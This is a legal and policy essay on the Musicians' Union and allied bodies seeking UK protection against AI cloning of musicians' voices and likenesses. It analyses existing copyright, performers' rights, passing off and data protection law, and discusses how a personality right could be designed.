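# Naomi Pohl and the Musicians' Union on legal protection against AI cloning of musicians' voices and likenesses

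## Who Naomi Pohl is and what she and the Musicians' Union are asking for

Naomi Pohl is the General Secretary of the Musicians' Union, the UK trade union for musicians. She speaks for the union to politicians and the press on AI and other issues. In November 2022, for example, she was a witness at the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Economics of music streaming* (2022) hearing in the House of Commons. The union has more than 35,000 members, few of whom are stars. In *How the Musicians’ Union wants to make streaming fair for artists*, Jarvis cites polling for the union in which 80 per cent of musicians and music creators earned less than £200 a month from streaming.

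Software that imitates a particular singer is now cheap and easy to use. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. A voice clone is a digital replica of a voice, made with a model trained on recordings of it, and can sing or say things the person never did. UK law gives people no general right over their voice or likeness (their recognisable appearance). The union, through a coalition it belongs to, wants lawmakers to strengthen protection.

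That coalition is the Council of Music Makers. Its other four members are The Ivors Academy (which represents songwriters and composers), the Featured Artists Coalition, the Music Producers Guild and the Music Managers Forum. Record labels and music publishers are not members. They often own the recordings and songs made by people the Council represents, and the two sides agree on some AI issues but not others.

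### How a voice clone is made

Someone who wants to clone a singer's voice first gathers recordings of it, usually with the instruments stripped out. They train a machine-learning model on these until it can reproduce what makes the voice recognisable: its tone, its vowels and the way it slides between notes. Somebody else then sings the new song, and the model replaces the sound of their voice with the cloned one while keeping the words, melody and timing. The converted vocal is laid over a backing track, as in ordinary music production, and the result goes to streaming services through a distributor.

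The best-known example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitates the voices of the singers Drake and The Weeknd. Its pseudonymous maker, ghostwriter977, reported using AI to replace their own vocal with the two imitations, according to *AI Drake and Publicity Rights Limitations in Policing AI-Generated Content* (2023), by the law firm Perkins Coie. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) says such work now takes minimal expertise.

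AI can also produce a voice very close to a real singer's without a model of that particular singer. Services such as Suno use a general music model trained on a great many recordings, and a user guides it with a written description or gives it a vocal to rework. When the output resembles a real singer, it is hard to tell whether the user intended the resemblance, the model drifted towards that singer, or it happened by chance.

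Musicians have two complaints about AI, which campaigners often treat as one. The first is that developers copy recordings to train models without asking anyone. The second is that people use models to imitate a particular person. *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith’s label*, an article from the trade news service Complete Music Update, links training to copyright in recordings and songs, and imitation to separate rights in the artist's voice, in countries that have such rights.

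A model may learn from thousands of singers without ever producing anything that resembles one of them. A developer could also imitate a singer without using their recordings, for example by hiring a good Drake impressionist and training a model on the impressionist's voice with full consent. Winning limits on training therefore may not protect singers from imitation. In the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped their preference for an exception that would have let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. That was a large victory for the music business, but it did not change the position of singers whose voices had been cloned.

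### What Pohl has said, and what others have said

Complete Music Update's *Musicians face “David and Goliath” battle with AI companies* (2024) reports Pohl's speech to the Labour Party conference in September 2024, in support of a motion on AI. She told delegates that AI-generated music was already "gobbling up opportunities for our members to make a living". She asked for explicit consent from human creators before anyone trains a model on their work. She criticised both technology firms and record labels, saying the labels "can’t rely on rights-grab contracts signed before AI music existed". The speech, as reported, covered training, consent and pay, but not cloned voices.

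Pohl also recorded short interviews for the National Music Council's *Voices on Generative AI*. The listed topics are consent and transparency when developers take in works, record keeping, labelling, pay, and the relationship between artists and fans. Voice and likeness are not listed, though the discussion of artists and fans could easily touch on impersonation.

The union itself has taken a similar position. In a motion to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, the Musicians' Union asked that human creators, "not just the current rights holders", decide whether AI may train on their music. It wanted those rights to be unwaivable and to stay with the creators. This demand is also about training, but it shows the union's general view that musicians tend to sign their rights away and that the law should stop them from having to.

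The explicit demands on voice and likeness come from the Council of Music Makers. The second principle in its *Five fundamentals for music and AI* is that AI companies and rights-holders must respect musicians' "publicity, personality and personal data rights" and may not exploit them without explicit consent. The Council wants the UK government to "clarify and strengthen these rights", although UK law has no general personality right (a right to control the use of one's voice, likeness and other identifying features). The other four principles cover consent to training, a fair share of the revenue, consultation over licensing, and labelling and transparency.

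A later statement, the Council of Music Makers' *Action Required*, summarises the position as consent, control and compensation. Consent must be opt-in, control covers both model training and the music the models generate, and compensation includes a share of lump sums, equity and legal settlements. Complete Music Update reports that Universal Music's deals with the AI companies Udio and Stability helped prompt the statement, and that the Council was still waiting for answers to questions about such deals that it had put to the major labels in July 2023. Most of the statement disputes licensing with the labels. It addresses voice and likeness near the end, where the Council urges lawmakers to strengthen "copyright and related laws".

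When the government consulted on copyright and AI, the Council backed a new digital replica right. It would be narrower than a personality right, covering only realistic imitations of a person's voice or likeness. The union has also published an article on personality rights by the legal academic Hayleigh Bosher. *Beyond Copyright* examines why copyright may not be enough and how personality rights could give creators more control over their image and voice. The union's decision to publish it suggests interest more than settled policy.

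### The argument and its first two premises

Put in order, the case for new protection against cloning has four premises:

1. A musician's voice and likeness are part of their livelihood and their identity.
2. Unauthorised clones take work from musicians, mislead listeners or harm reputations.
3. Existing UK law gives most musicians no usable remedy.
4. A new or stronger right would give them one.

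For singers, the first premise is hard to dispute. Complete Music Update (2023) reported that the Sony Music executive Dennis Kooker told a US Senate forum, "An artist literally makes their livelihood from their voice". But many of the union's members do not sing for a living. Colleagues might recognise an orchestral horn player's sound, yet hardly anyone streams a record because they recognise the horn. A right over voice and likeness would do less for that player than for a singer, so the premise is weaker across the membership as a whole.

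The second premise needs more work, because it bundles three harms and the evidence for them is uneven.

"Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of two singers without their knowledge, is the usual example. It came out on 4 April 2023 and became popular after a clip appeared on TikTok on 15 April. The UK Government says it had over 9 million views and streams before it was removed, while the U.S. Copyright Office gives figures of over 15 million views on social media and 600,000 listens on Spotify. It is less clear whether listeners thought the voices were real. At least one person knew they weren't. Music Business Worldwide's *AI ‘fake Drake’ track deleted on Spotify, YouTube, TikTok* describes copies that other users posted after the official versions came down, including a TikTok video with the caption "Vibing to this GHOSTWR!TER & Drake before the lawsuit".

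A year later Davies (2024), speaking to a US Senate committee for the streaming services' trade body, used the same song to argue that the problem was small. Davies said that there was no "epidemic" of voice clones in the charts, that no later clone had drawn nearly as much attention, and that the services had removed the song quickly under existing law.

Later events have weakened the first half of that argument. In October 2025 "I Run", a dance track by an act named Haven, went viral on TikTok with a vocal that many fans took for the British singer Jorja Smith. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*, it was on course to chart in the UK and the US when streaming services removed it after notices alleging artist impersonation.

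Harrison Walker, the producer behind Haven, says he sang the part himself and used Suno to turn it into a female voice, with a prompt for a "soulful" sound. So "I Run" may not be a voice clone in the strict sense. Smith's label, FAMM, replies that the marketing was designed to cause confusion, and that Walker later invited Smith to sing on a remix because he needed to make the track legitimate. Complete Music Update, citing *The Guardian*, adds that many of Haven's posts carried a hashtag of Smith's name, which makes it harder to call the resemblance an accident. FAMM also says it will seek a share of the song if the model was trained on Smith's music, though the complaint about imitation doesn't depend on that training.

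Record companies' counts have grown too. Warner Music Group and Sony Music told the government's consultation that several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists had appeared on streaming services in recent years, and that takedown notices had had mixed success. Sony alone had requested more than 135,000 takedowns by 18 March 2026, when it announced the figure, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music for removal*. The figure a year earlier was 75,000, according to Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*.

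These figures come from Sony, which has an interest in reporting large numbers. They count requests and don't show how many people listened to each track. They also seem to cover more than cloned voices, since two labels reported "several thousand" clones at roughly the same time as one of them reported 75,000 requests. The artists are people like Beyoncé and Harry Styles, who have Sony's lawyers to help them.

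Emily Portman, a folk singer in Sheffield, is much closer to the union's ordinary members. In July 2025 people began to congratulate her on a new album, *Orca*, which she had not made. In *A fake AI album released in my name*, Portman describes finding it under her name on Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon, with the harp that features in her own records, fairy-tale song titles and lettering much like that on her last album cover. Apple removed it within 24 hours. Spotify took weeks and asked which law the album broke, which she answered with the union's help. By then a second fake had appeared. She never found out who was responsible.

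One listener wrote to her in distress at having streamed the album in good faith, so the fake clearly misled people. AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025) reports that fraudulent AI tracks are appearing more and more often in artists' own profiles. Portman's account is also relevant to Davies's second point, that removal works. How quickly a track is removed seems to depend a good deal on which service has it and who is asking.

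It is less clear that this was voice cloning. Portman believes the model was trained on her catalogue, which is a reasonable guess, but she describes the singing as having a folky lilt with "a synthetic pop edge". People were deceived mainly because her name was at the top of the page. Better identity checks by distributors, which she also asks for, might have stopped *Orca* without any new right over voices.

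Lost income is the harm with the weakest evidence. Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) gives the example of Holding Absence, a Welsh band whose likeness and style an AI project called Bleeding Verse reportedly copied. The project soon had a larger streaming audience than the band, but nobody has shown how many of those listeners would otherwise have played Holding Absence. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, counts the displacement of creative workers among the harms of replicas, and representatives of performers told the government that it is already happening.

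However, much of the lost work that musicians describe comes from competition with AI music in general, rather than from cloning. Pohl is referring to this competition when she talks of vanishing opportunities, as is Portman when describing clients who choose AI music over a composer. A client who buys a generic AI jingle, for example, hasn't cloned anyone. Most of the union's members make under £200 a month from streaming, so diverted streams cannot be their main loss from cloning. Confused fans and a damaged reputation probably matter more to them.

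So the second premise holds, mostly because of deception and damage to reputation. Clear labels on AI music, which Pohl, the Council and FAMM all want, would prevent a fair amount of the deception, but they wouldn't help a singer who objects to an openly labelled clone.

### Replicas made with consent

Some musicians want to be cloned. Massey University's *Music is at the forefront of AI disruption* mentions that Grimes invited other people to make new music with AI versions of her voice, and it also cites earlier work by the composer Holly Herndon. Herndon and Mat Dryhurst told Mixmag that they took a songbook to 15 choirs around the UK, recorded them to train AI models, and arranged for all the singers to own the dataset jointly. The UK Government says musicians could also use replicas to put out more music, do more with fans, or take on commercial work. Pohl told the Labour conference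 that AI could bring "extraordinary benefits" to the creative industries, among others.

This is an argument against a ban, which the Council has not asked for, but not against a consent rule, since singers can sell permission only if others need it. A harder problem is who gains. The people the government met from across the creative industries thought the opportunities lay particularly with more famous performers, and a famous singer's licensed clone can replace a session singer on backing vocals without the session singer's consent.

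Suno and Warner, which now have a licensing deal, both accept that an artist must agree before AI produces music in that artist's voice. Companies that sign licences have therefore already accepted part of the Council's position, but whoever put *Orca* on Portman's page had not signed one.

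## Why current UK law rarely protects a cloned voice

The third premise is that UK law gives most musicians no usable remedy against a clone. Campaigners sometimes go further and claim there is no protection at all. In November 2026 Equity, the union for actors and other performers, organised an open letter to the Culture Secretary, signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and others. They wrote of digital replicas, "Currently, there are no protections in place," according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

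The UK Government lists intellectual property, data protection, defamation, online safety rules and criminal offences among the laws that can apply to a cloned voice. But they all have conditions that an ordinary musician may not meet.

An invented case shows the difficulties. Ruth is a session singer, paid a fee to sing on other people's records. A few years ago she sang on a dance track and assigned (transferred) her rights in the recording to a label. Few listeners know her name. A stranger trains a model on her vocal from that track and releases a song in her cloned voice, with new words and a new tune, under a made-up artist name. Ruth and a couple of the producers who hire her recognise her voice at once.

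### Copyright

A record usually involves separate copyrights in the sound recording, the lyrics and the music, but none covers the singer's voice. *Hand built by robots*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that UK copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice's timbre.

To win, a copyright owner must show that someone copied all or a substantial part of a protected work. The stranger's song has its own words and tune and uses none of the old recording, so it probably doesn't infringe.

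To train the model, the stranger had to copy the old recording, and Bird & Bird thinks that doing this in the UK is likely to infringe copyright. There is therefore a decent claim over the training copies and a poor one over the song. The remedies for infringement include damages and the destruction of infringing copies, but if the song isn't an infringing copy, winning on training may not get the song removed from Spotify.

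Ruth can't bring either claim anyway, because she doesn't own the copyright in the recording. The first owner of that copyright is the recording's producer, and the label now has it. The label might sue, or it might decide that selling the stranger a licence is more profitable.

Claims over training are also harder to bring against a large company that may have trained its model abroad than against an individual working in the UK. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the main UK case so far, Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim of primary infringement at trial. Bosher recounts that the judge rejected its claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies.

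Ruth would be better placed if the stranger had trained on videos she filmed of herself singing at home, because she would normally own the copyright in them and could sue over the copying herself. She would still have to prove which recordings the stranger used, and UK law doesn't make AI developers disclose their training data.

### Performers' rights and moral rights

Performers' rights look more promising, because they initially belong to the performer and don't depend on fame. Part 2 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA) sets them out, and for a released sound recording they last 70 years from the end of the year of release. Section 182 bars anyone from recording a live performance without the performer's consent. Section 182A covers copying the recording, and the sections after it cover distributing copies and using or dealing in recordings made without consent.

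Ruth assigned her rights over copying and distribution to the label. She keeps her rights under sections 182, 183 and 184 because performers can't assign them during their lifetime. But those rights concern recordings made without consent, and she consented to the session.

Even if she had kept all her rights, they probably wouldn't cover the new song. In *Artificial intelligence and performers' rights* (2020), a submission to the UK Intellectual Property Office, the legal academic Mathilde Pavis explains that the CDPA controls the recording of a performance and the copying of that recording, but not imitation of the performance. She gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's speeches, where performers' rights cover copies of the tapes but an actor may deliver the same speech in a very close imitation of Thatcher's voice. On this reading, software that synthesises the voice without copying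 the tapes into its output is in the same position as the actor.

The Act may well give performers' rights in the new track to the stranger who sang the guide vocal that the model converted, and none to Ruth. Her lawyer could argue that a "recording" of a performance includes one made "directly or indirectly" from another recording of it, and the clone does derive indirectly from hers. But it must still be a recording of that performance, and Ruth never performed this song.

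Moral rights are the rights to be credited and to object to derogatory treatment. Ruth can't have transferred hers to the label, but she may have waived them, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya says performers often do. This example assumes she didn't.

Section 205C gives Ruth the right to be named as the performer if she has asserted it in writing. She didn't perform the new song, so she has no right to a credit on it. Section 205F lets her object if someone distorts her performance in a way that harms her reputation. She might use it against a mangled version of the old dance track, but a new song doesn't distort any performance she gave. Even if the stranger had put her name on the release, she couldn't use the right against false attribution in section 84, because it covers authors and film directors but not performers.

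### Trade marks and passing off

People can register parts of their identity as trade marks, as Cliff Richard has done with his name and signature. In theory a singer can register a clip of their voice if the public associates the clip with one business, but they can't register their voice in general. The protection also depends on the words in the clip, so it may not help against a clone that sings different ones. Ruth has registered nothing, and nobody would recognise a clip of her as a brand.

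Passing off is a civil claim against traders who mislead the public about whose goods they are selling, or who has approved them. The claimant must prove goodwill (roughly, a reputation that brings in custom), a misrepresentation likely to mislead consumers, and resulting damage.

In March 2012 the fashion chain Topshop began selling a T-shirt with a photograph of Rihanna on it. Topshop had a licence from the photographer but not from her. She sued, and in *Fenty v Arcadia* the High Court judge, Birss (2013), said at the outset that England has "no such thing as a free standing general right" to control one's image. Copyright did not help Rihanna either, because the photographer owned it. Up to this point her position was much like Ruth's.

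Rihanna won because of her fame and her links to fashion. The judge found that by 2012 many people, particularly young women aged 13 to 30, saw her as a style icon and would take her wearing a garment as an endorsement. Topshop was also a leading high street shop, where customers might expect to find clothes that celebrities had approved.

The Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015), but one judge thought the claim needed both Rihanna's past public association with Topshop and the distinctive features of that particular photograph, according to the law firm RPC's *Court of Appeal confirms Rihanna's image protected*. In an earlier case, ABBA failed to get an injunction against merchandise bearing the band's pictures because the court saw no confusion.

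Ruth has some goodwill among the producers who hire her. If the stranger had offered those producers "Ruth's voice" at half her fee, she might have an argument. But the stranger released a song to the public, and listeners who have never heard of Ruth can't be misled into thinking she made it. The UK Government also thinks lesser-known artists are unlikely to have enough reputation to succeed.

If the stranger had cloned Rihanna and labelled the song "AI-generated", she might not be able to prove passing off. No UK court has yet decided a passing-off claim over a digital replica, and the government says it is unclear whether a song labelled this way would still involve a misrepresentation. The law firm Simkins' *APPG on Music report calls for new UK 'personality right'* points out that misrepresentation is hard to establish when a seller openly markets goods as "unofficial". Bosher makes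 a similar point about *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, a television show with face-swapped celebrities, whose audience knew that the celebrities weren't really there.

However, "AI-generated" only describes how a product was made, while "unofficial" means that the star hasn't approved it. Grimes has invited people to use AI versions of her voice, and some music companies now license AI services, so a listener could reasonably assume that an AI Rihanna track had Rihanna's permission. Her claim against Topshop succeeded because customers made the same mistake about its product. An "AI-generated" label on its own therefore shouldn't defeat a star's claim, although "unauthorised AI clone" probably would.

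### Data protection

Data protection may offer Ruth her best claim, partly because she can't have assigned it to the label. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so anyone who processes it needs a lawful basis. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers* suggests that performers could try using their right to have their data erased.

Ruth would have to show that the stranger processed information about her as an identifiable person. That seems manageable for the training copy, particularly if the stranger knew whose vocal it was. It would be harder for the song, which doesn't name her, and it is debatable whether a synthetic voice singing words she never sang is information about her. The stranger could also try to rely on the exemption for artistic material, which depends on a public interest in publication.

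Bosher thinks privacy and data protection law are unlikely to help against most unauthorised deepfakes, but discusses data protection only briefly and mainly in relation to employees. Equity complained to the government that the courts weren't properly enforcing performers' data protection rights. The British Equity Collecting Society, which represents audiovisual performers, wanted more resources for the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The regulator itself said that "a combination of different approaches may need to be considered", which doesn't suggest much confidence that data protection law is enough on its own.

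### Amending performers' rights

One remedy is to amend existing sections of the CDPA. Pavis proposed that section 182(1) should treat synthesising a live performance as recording it, and that section 182A should treat synthesising a recorded performance as copying the recording. Alternatively, Parliament could add a separate right to control the reproduction of performances.

She argues that imitation never seriously threatened performers while only humans could do it, but that AI can do it on a far larger scale. She compares the effect to the arrival of sound recording and film in the early twentieth century. There is also a commercial argument that performers struggle to sell permission to synthesise their work if the law doesn't clearly require anyone to ask.

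Equity has campaigned for similar changes. According to *Actors Act Against AI*, it wanted the CDPA to give performers rights over computer-generated likenesses. Mishcon de Reya adds that the union wants moral rights that performers can't waive. For its 2022 report, *Stop AI Stealing the Show*, Equity surveyed 430 performing arts practitioners. Of those who had done AI work, 79 per cent felt they didn't fully understand their performers' rights, which is one reason to worry about what performers sign. In 2026 Equity called for personality rights, the wider alternative.

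Equity also wants the UK to ratify the Beijing Treaty, an international agreement on performances in film and video. Ratification could give actors the moral rights that singers already have in sound recordings, so it would do little for Ruth.

The Musicians' Union's known demands, such as those in its motion to the Trades Union Congress, concern AI training. Pavis and Equity proposed extending performers' rights to imitations, and that proposal shouldn't be attributed to Pohl or her union.

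Under Pavis's version of section 182A, the new song could count as a copy of Ruth's recorded performance. The owner of the right could then sue over the song itself without proving fame or confusion, which would be a big improvement, but the owner might be the label rather than Ruth. Section 182A creates a property right, the kind of right Ruth assigned. If her contract transferred all rights in the recording, including any Parliament might create later, the label could take over the new claim and license her clone to the stranger. Pohl's objection to labels relying on contracts from before AI music would apply here too. To help Ruth, Parliament would have to make the new right unassignable or say that old contracts don't transfer it.

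Stronger moral rights would at least stay with the singer. If Parliament made them unwaivable and extended them to imitations, she could object to a clone singing something degrading. She still couldn't object to it singing pleasant pop songs, which are probably what would take work away from her.

Performers' rights also fit this harm poorly, because they protect particular performances and a voice clone captures what many performances have in common. If the stranger trained the clone on 40 tracks, it is unclear which of them the new song copies. A court could decide, but Ruth would need to know what was in the training data.

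A cloner could also avoid using the singer's recordings by hiring a soundalike. It is also unclear what would happen with "I Run", the track that many fans thought was sung by Jorja Smith. Pavis has a category of "pure" synthesis, which uses no source material attributed to any one performer, and it might include a general music model whose output happens to sound like somebody. The separate right over reproducing performances could be too broad, and might cover tribute acts unless Parliament limited it to machine imitation.

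### Is existing law enough?

Film and television producers and technology firms generally told the government that existing law gives people enough control if it can be properly enforced. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American film and television producers, warned that even a law limited to unauthorised replicas could discourage storytelling and parody. The Producers' Alliance for Cinema and Television wanted robust transparency about AI training instead.

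Some technology firms are open to targeted legislation. OpenAI's *UK AI and copyright consultation* response lists passing off, performers' rights, sound recording rights and data protection as existing protections, but says targeted legislation "could fill in any gaps". Google prefers targeted legislation to using copyright law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK AI and copyright consultation*. UK Music (2024), an umbrella body for the music industry, agrees that legal instruments exist and asks for clarity about how they apply to AI.

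The producers have a point. The government heard that people make some use of data protection law but little use of other existing laws. Nobody has tested passing off against a voice clone in court, so we can't be sure it would fail. A star like Rihanna has goodwill and can afford good lawyers, so existing law might be enough for her.

OpenAI's list does little for Ruth, though. She lacks the public goodwill that a passing-off claim requires, performers' rights don't cover the new song, and the label owns the rights in the sound recording, so better enforcement of those rights can't help her. Full transparency about training would mostly help the label. Data protection is the exception, and a well-funded test case there would be worth bringing before anyone declares the existing law useless.

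In 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the copyright framework isn't outdated on AI training and that the problem is widespread unlicensed use, as SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) reports. The committee also proposed new law on digital replicas, according to the law firm Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas*. These positions are consistent and fit Ruth's case quite well, because copyright owners have rights over training copies that they can try to enforce, while Ruth has no clear right over imitation.

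Even if Ruth has a legal claim, she has to find the stranger. Emily Portman never learned who made *Orca*. Bosher mentions the Norwich Pharmacal order, which a court can use to make a website operator identify an anonymous publisher. But Ruth would have to pay for the application before knowing whether there was anyone worth suing.

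## What a UK personality right would have to decide

Ruth, the session singer, has no clear right over a song in her cloned voice, so campaigners want Parliament to create one. Most call it a personality right, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

A personality right in the strict sense applies whatever technology someone uses, so it would cover both a voice clone and a real photograph on a T-shirt, which is what Rihanna sued over. A digital replica right would cover the clone but not the photograph. Amended performers' rights would protect performances, so Ruth could object to a clone that imitated her singing but not to the use of her photograph.

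Denmark, France and Germany have statutory provisions on personality rights, according to Clifford Chance. Two of the most developed UK proposals come from Equity and from Hayleigh Bosher, whose article the Musicians' Union published.

Bosher proposes that Parliament add a right in a person's voice, image, name and likeness to the CDPA. People would have the right without being famous or registering anything, and it would cover non-commercial uses too. Equity's plan, as Inquisitr describes it, would give professional performers a property right, so that they could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. It would also let everyone object to unauthorised digital replicas and false attribution. Equity calls the whole plan personality rights, but the part for everyone is close to a digital replica right.

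### Who has the right, and over what

A law that protected only performers would leave out most victims of sexual deepfakes, mainly women who aren't celebrities. A right for everyone is easier to defend on principle, but it would also cover politicians, whom Equity's letter mentions, and satirists need to be able to imitate them.

A fame requirement would be the worst choice for the union's members. In India, the Bollywood singer Arijit Singh won a Bombay High Court order to remove unauthorised clones of his voice. But the Indian right belongs to celebrities, as Bosher points out. Ruth would fail there for much the same reason she would probably fail in a passing off claim in the UK.

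Lawmakers would also have to list the features the right covers. Equity wants appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. The Bombay court went further and recognised Singh's vocal style and technique. A longer list would make the right harder to evade, but singers learn style and technique from each other, so protecting those features could restrict ordinary musical influence.

It matters whether the right covers names. Emily Portman would struggle to prove that the voice on *Orca* was a clone of hers, but whoever released the album plainly used her name. Bosher's right would cover that use of her name, while a right limited to realistic imitations of voice and likeness might not.

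Parliament would also have to decide whether people must prove harm. In the TUC's *Motion 64 New rights to address AI-generated digital replicas*, Equity asked for everyone to have a right to object to a "harmful" replica. Ruth's clone sings pleasant pop songs, so she might have to prove that she had lost work because of it, and lost work is the harm with the weakest evidence. A commercial-use requirement would suit her better, since the stranger's song earns royalties, but it wouldn't cover free uploads. Bosher would require neither harm nor commercial use. Parliament could let people object without proving harm and reserve compensation for commercial uses, which the motion also mentions.

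Proposals differ most widely on what happens after death. Bosher wants the right to last for 70 years after death, in line with copyright, while Equity wants some protection after death but not necessarily for ever. The MP Chi Onwurah has suggested a different kind of law, based on consent under data protection rules. Her *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* gives deceased people as an example of a possible exemption.

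Bosher argues that a persona carries a personal stamp, much as an original work does. I doubt that would persuade a historian. If the right covered people who are already dead, a documentary-maker might need permission from Winston Churchill's heirs to recreate his voice until the end of 2035. A shorter term would still stop companies from releasing "new" songs by a singer who has just died.

### Whether performers can sign the right away

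The choice that matters most to working musicians is whether they can transfer the right. Performers have generally wanted control they can't sign away, while bodies that represent them commercially have often wanted a right that performers can assign.

Suppose Parliament gives Ruth an assignable right. Her next session contract has a new clause that assigns all rights in her voice to the label, for all AI uses, for ever. She can refuse, but the label can hire another singer, so she signs. The label then licenses her voice to an AI company as part of a deal covering thousands of performers. A producer who used to book Ruth now pays for her clone instead, and she can't object because the right is no longer hers. She may also need the label's permission to license her own voice elsewhere.

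Musicians' representatives say companies are already asking for this kind of permission. On 22 June 2026, a group of organisations representing artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals* (2026). They said that major labels and publishers were telling artists and songwriters in writing that they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and that new contracts had AI clauses as a standard condition of signing. They gave no figures and named no companies, so it is hard to know how common either practice is.

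The signatories want consent to be specific and active. They don't want companies to bury it in catch-all wording, take rights in perpetuity or make consent a condition of a new deal. They also want artists to know how to withdraw. The letter describes image and personality rights as belonging to artists rather than labels. British artists have no general personality right, though the letter's description may be true in some of the signatories' countries.

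Three of the five members of the Council of Music Makers signed the letter: the Featured Artists Coalition, The Ivors Academy and the Music Managers Forum. The Musicians' Union and the Music Producers Guild aren't listed as signatories. They may not disagree with it, since the Council had already demanded explicit consent on behalf of all five members, but the letter isn't a statement of the union's position.

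Neither Pohl nor the union appears to have said that a personality right should be unwaivable, but the union would probably take that view. Its closest statement is its TUC motion for unwaivable rights over AI training, and it would be odd for the union to want musicians to keep control over training but be able to sell control of their voices outright.

"Unwaivable" and "unassignable" also mean different things. Waiving a right means agreeing not to enforce it, while assigning it means giving it to someone else. Bosher calls her proposed right unwaivable, but she also suggests performers should receive a payment set by law in return for any transfer. Under that version, Ruth's label could still gain control of her voice, but it would have to pay her.

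Section 182D of the CDPA is a precedent for protecting the payment. It entitles performers to a share of the money when a radio station plays their record. They can assign that entitlement only to a collecting society, and a contract can't exclude it. This works well for income, but it doesn't allow a singer to refuse permission.

The best argument for letting performers assign the right is that somebody has to enforce it, and Ruth can't send 135,000 takedown requests as Sony can. But a performer can authorise a label, a union or a collecting society to act against clones without giving up ownership, which I think answers that argument. A star might also want to sell the right for a large sum, as some songwriters sell their catalogues. If the right couldn't be assigned, they would have to make do with licensing, and it isn't obvious why the law should stop them from selling.

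A ban on assignment wouldn't be enough, because an exclusive, worldwide and permanent licence gives a label almost everything that an assignment would. Parliament would also have to limit how long a licence can last and require each licence to describe the uses it covers. It should define "unwaivable" so that a singer can still make an open invitation like Grimes's, but no contract can take away her power to change her mind about future uses.

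Even then, a label could refuse to book any session singer who wouldn't grant a short, specific licence. Individual rights do little to prevent that, but collective agreements might. Equity's motion calls for licensing through existing collective bargaining. Bargaining also has limits. Equity's proposed 2026 agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body, included protections on digital replicas, but Inquisitr, citing *Deadline*, reports that the union failed to win safeguards on deleting the replicas.

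### Tribute acts, parodies, soundalikes and guitarists

A personality right without a suitable exception could require a singer who performs as Freddie Mercury in pubs to get permission from Mercury's estate, because he uses Mercury's name and likeness and imitates his voice. Some of the Musicians' Union's own members probably make part of their living from tribute acts like this, so the union has a reason to be careful about what it asks for. A digital replica right would not affect him unless he used software to make his voice sound more like Mercury's.

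Bosher argues against laws aimed at a particular technology because they go out of date, and thinks the law should define what it protects instead. Her argument is reasonable, and it explains why she prefers a personality right. But limiting the law to a particular technology is useful in the pub singer's case, because people have tolerated human impressionists for centuries. The new problem is software that lets anyone produce a convincing imitation in minutes.

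Parody is harder, since a parodist may need a realistic clone. A comedian might release a song about a pop star's ticket prices in a clone of the star's voice, and most people would want the law to allow it. Bosher suggests exceptions for uses such as criticism, review and quotation, and says the UK could follow Denmark's proposed law, which exempts caricature, satire, parody and pastiche. The Danish exception does not cover imitations that are misinformation and could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

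The ticket-price song would probably pass that test. The case is less clear if the same cloned voice sings a joke about trains. The star isn't the target, and the comedian uses the voice mainly because people like it. A broad pastiche exception might allow this, but it might also allow much of what musicians are complaining about.

A natural soundalike is someone whose ordinary singing voice resembles a star's. They must be free to sing, and a digital replica right would let them. It is harder to decide what should happen when they license a model of their own voice to an AI company, because both singers then have a claim to nearly the same sound. If resemblance alone created liability, the less famous singer could never sell such a licence. If the law required an intention to imitate the star, the star would have to prove it, perhaps from the prompts or the marketing. For "I Run", the hashtags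 naming Jorja Smith would be useful evidence. I prefer the intention test, despite the extra burden on the star, because a resemblance test would take away a person's right to license their own voice.

The last case is a guitarist with a distinctive touch. A stranger trains a model on her solos and releases, under a made-up name, instrumental tracks that her colleagues would mistake for hers. The tracks don't use her voice, face or name. Neither Bosher's four features nor a digital replica right would help her, and Equity's "movement" probably wouldn't either, because an audio track doesn't show her playing.

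Parliament could add playing style to the list, but guitarists learn by copying other guitarists, and a right in style could let one player stop another from using a familiar way of bending notes. Mathilde Pavis's proposal to amend performers' rights seems to suit her better because it doesn't depend on a voice. But like Ruth, she would have to link the new tracks to particular recordings, and her label might own the claim.

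A union with so many instrumentalists may therefore need both remedies, or it may decide that its existing demands about AI training matter more to most of its members.

### Liability and free expression

A right enforceable only against the person who made a replica would often be useless, because that person can be hard to identify. Portman never found out who made *Orca*. Bosher wants regulation to cover the people who generate, possess or share unauthorised deepfakes, the platforms that host them and the developers whose tools produce them. Google objects that such wide liability would discourage developers from designing creative tools, because they might count as co-creators of whatever a user makes.

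Google's objection has some merit for a general music model, because the developer can't easily know which of millions of outputs will sound like Ruth. It has much less merit for a service that advertises a clone of a named singer. For musicians, the most useful duty would probably be one on streaming services, which can take a song down without anyone identifying the uploader. In its motion, Equity asks for this kind of notice and takedown procedure, which is already familiar in copyright.

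The Motion Picture Association, the technology trade body techUK and the AI company Anthropic have raised concerns about free expression or an overbroad right. Google told the government's consultation that a personality right would threaten creative and free expression. Researchers cited by Bosher mention film biographies, which may need a replica of a real person. The National Union of Journalists proposed an amendment to Equity's TUC motion to protect news photography and video, in case people used the new rights to avoid legitimate scrutiny.

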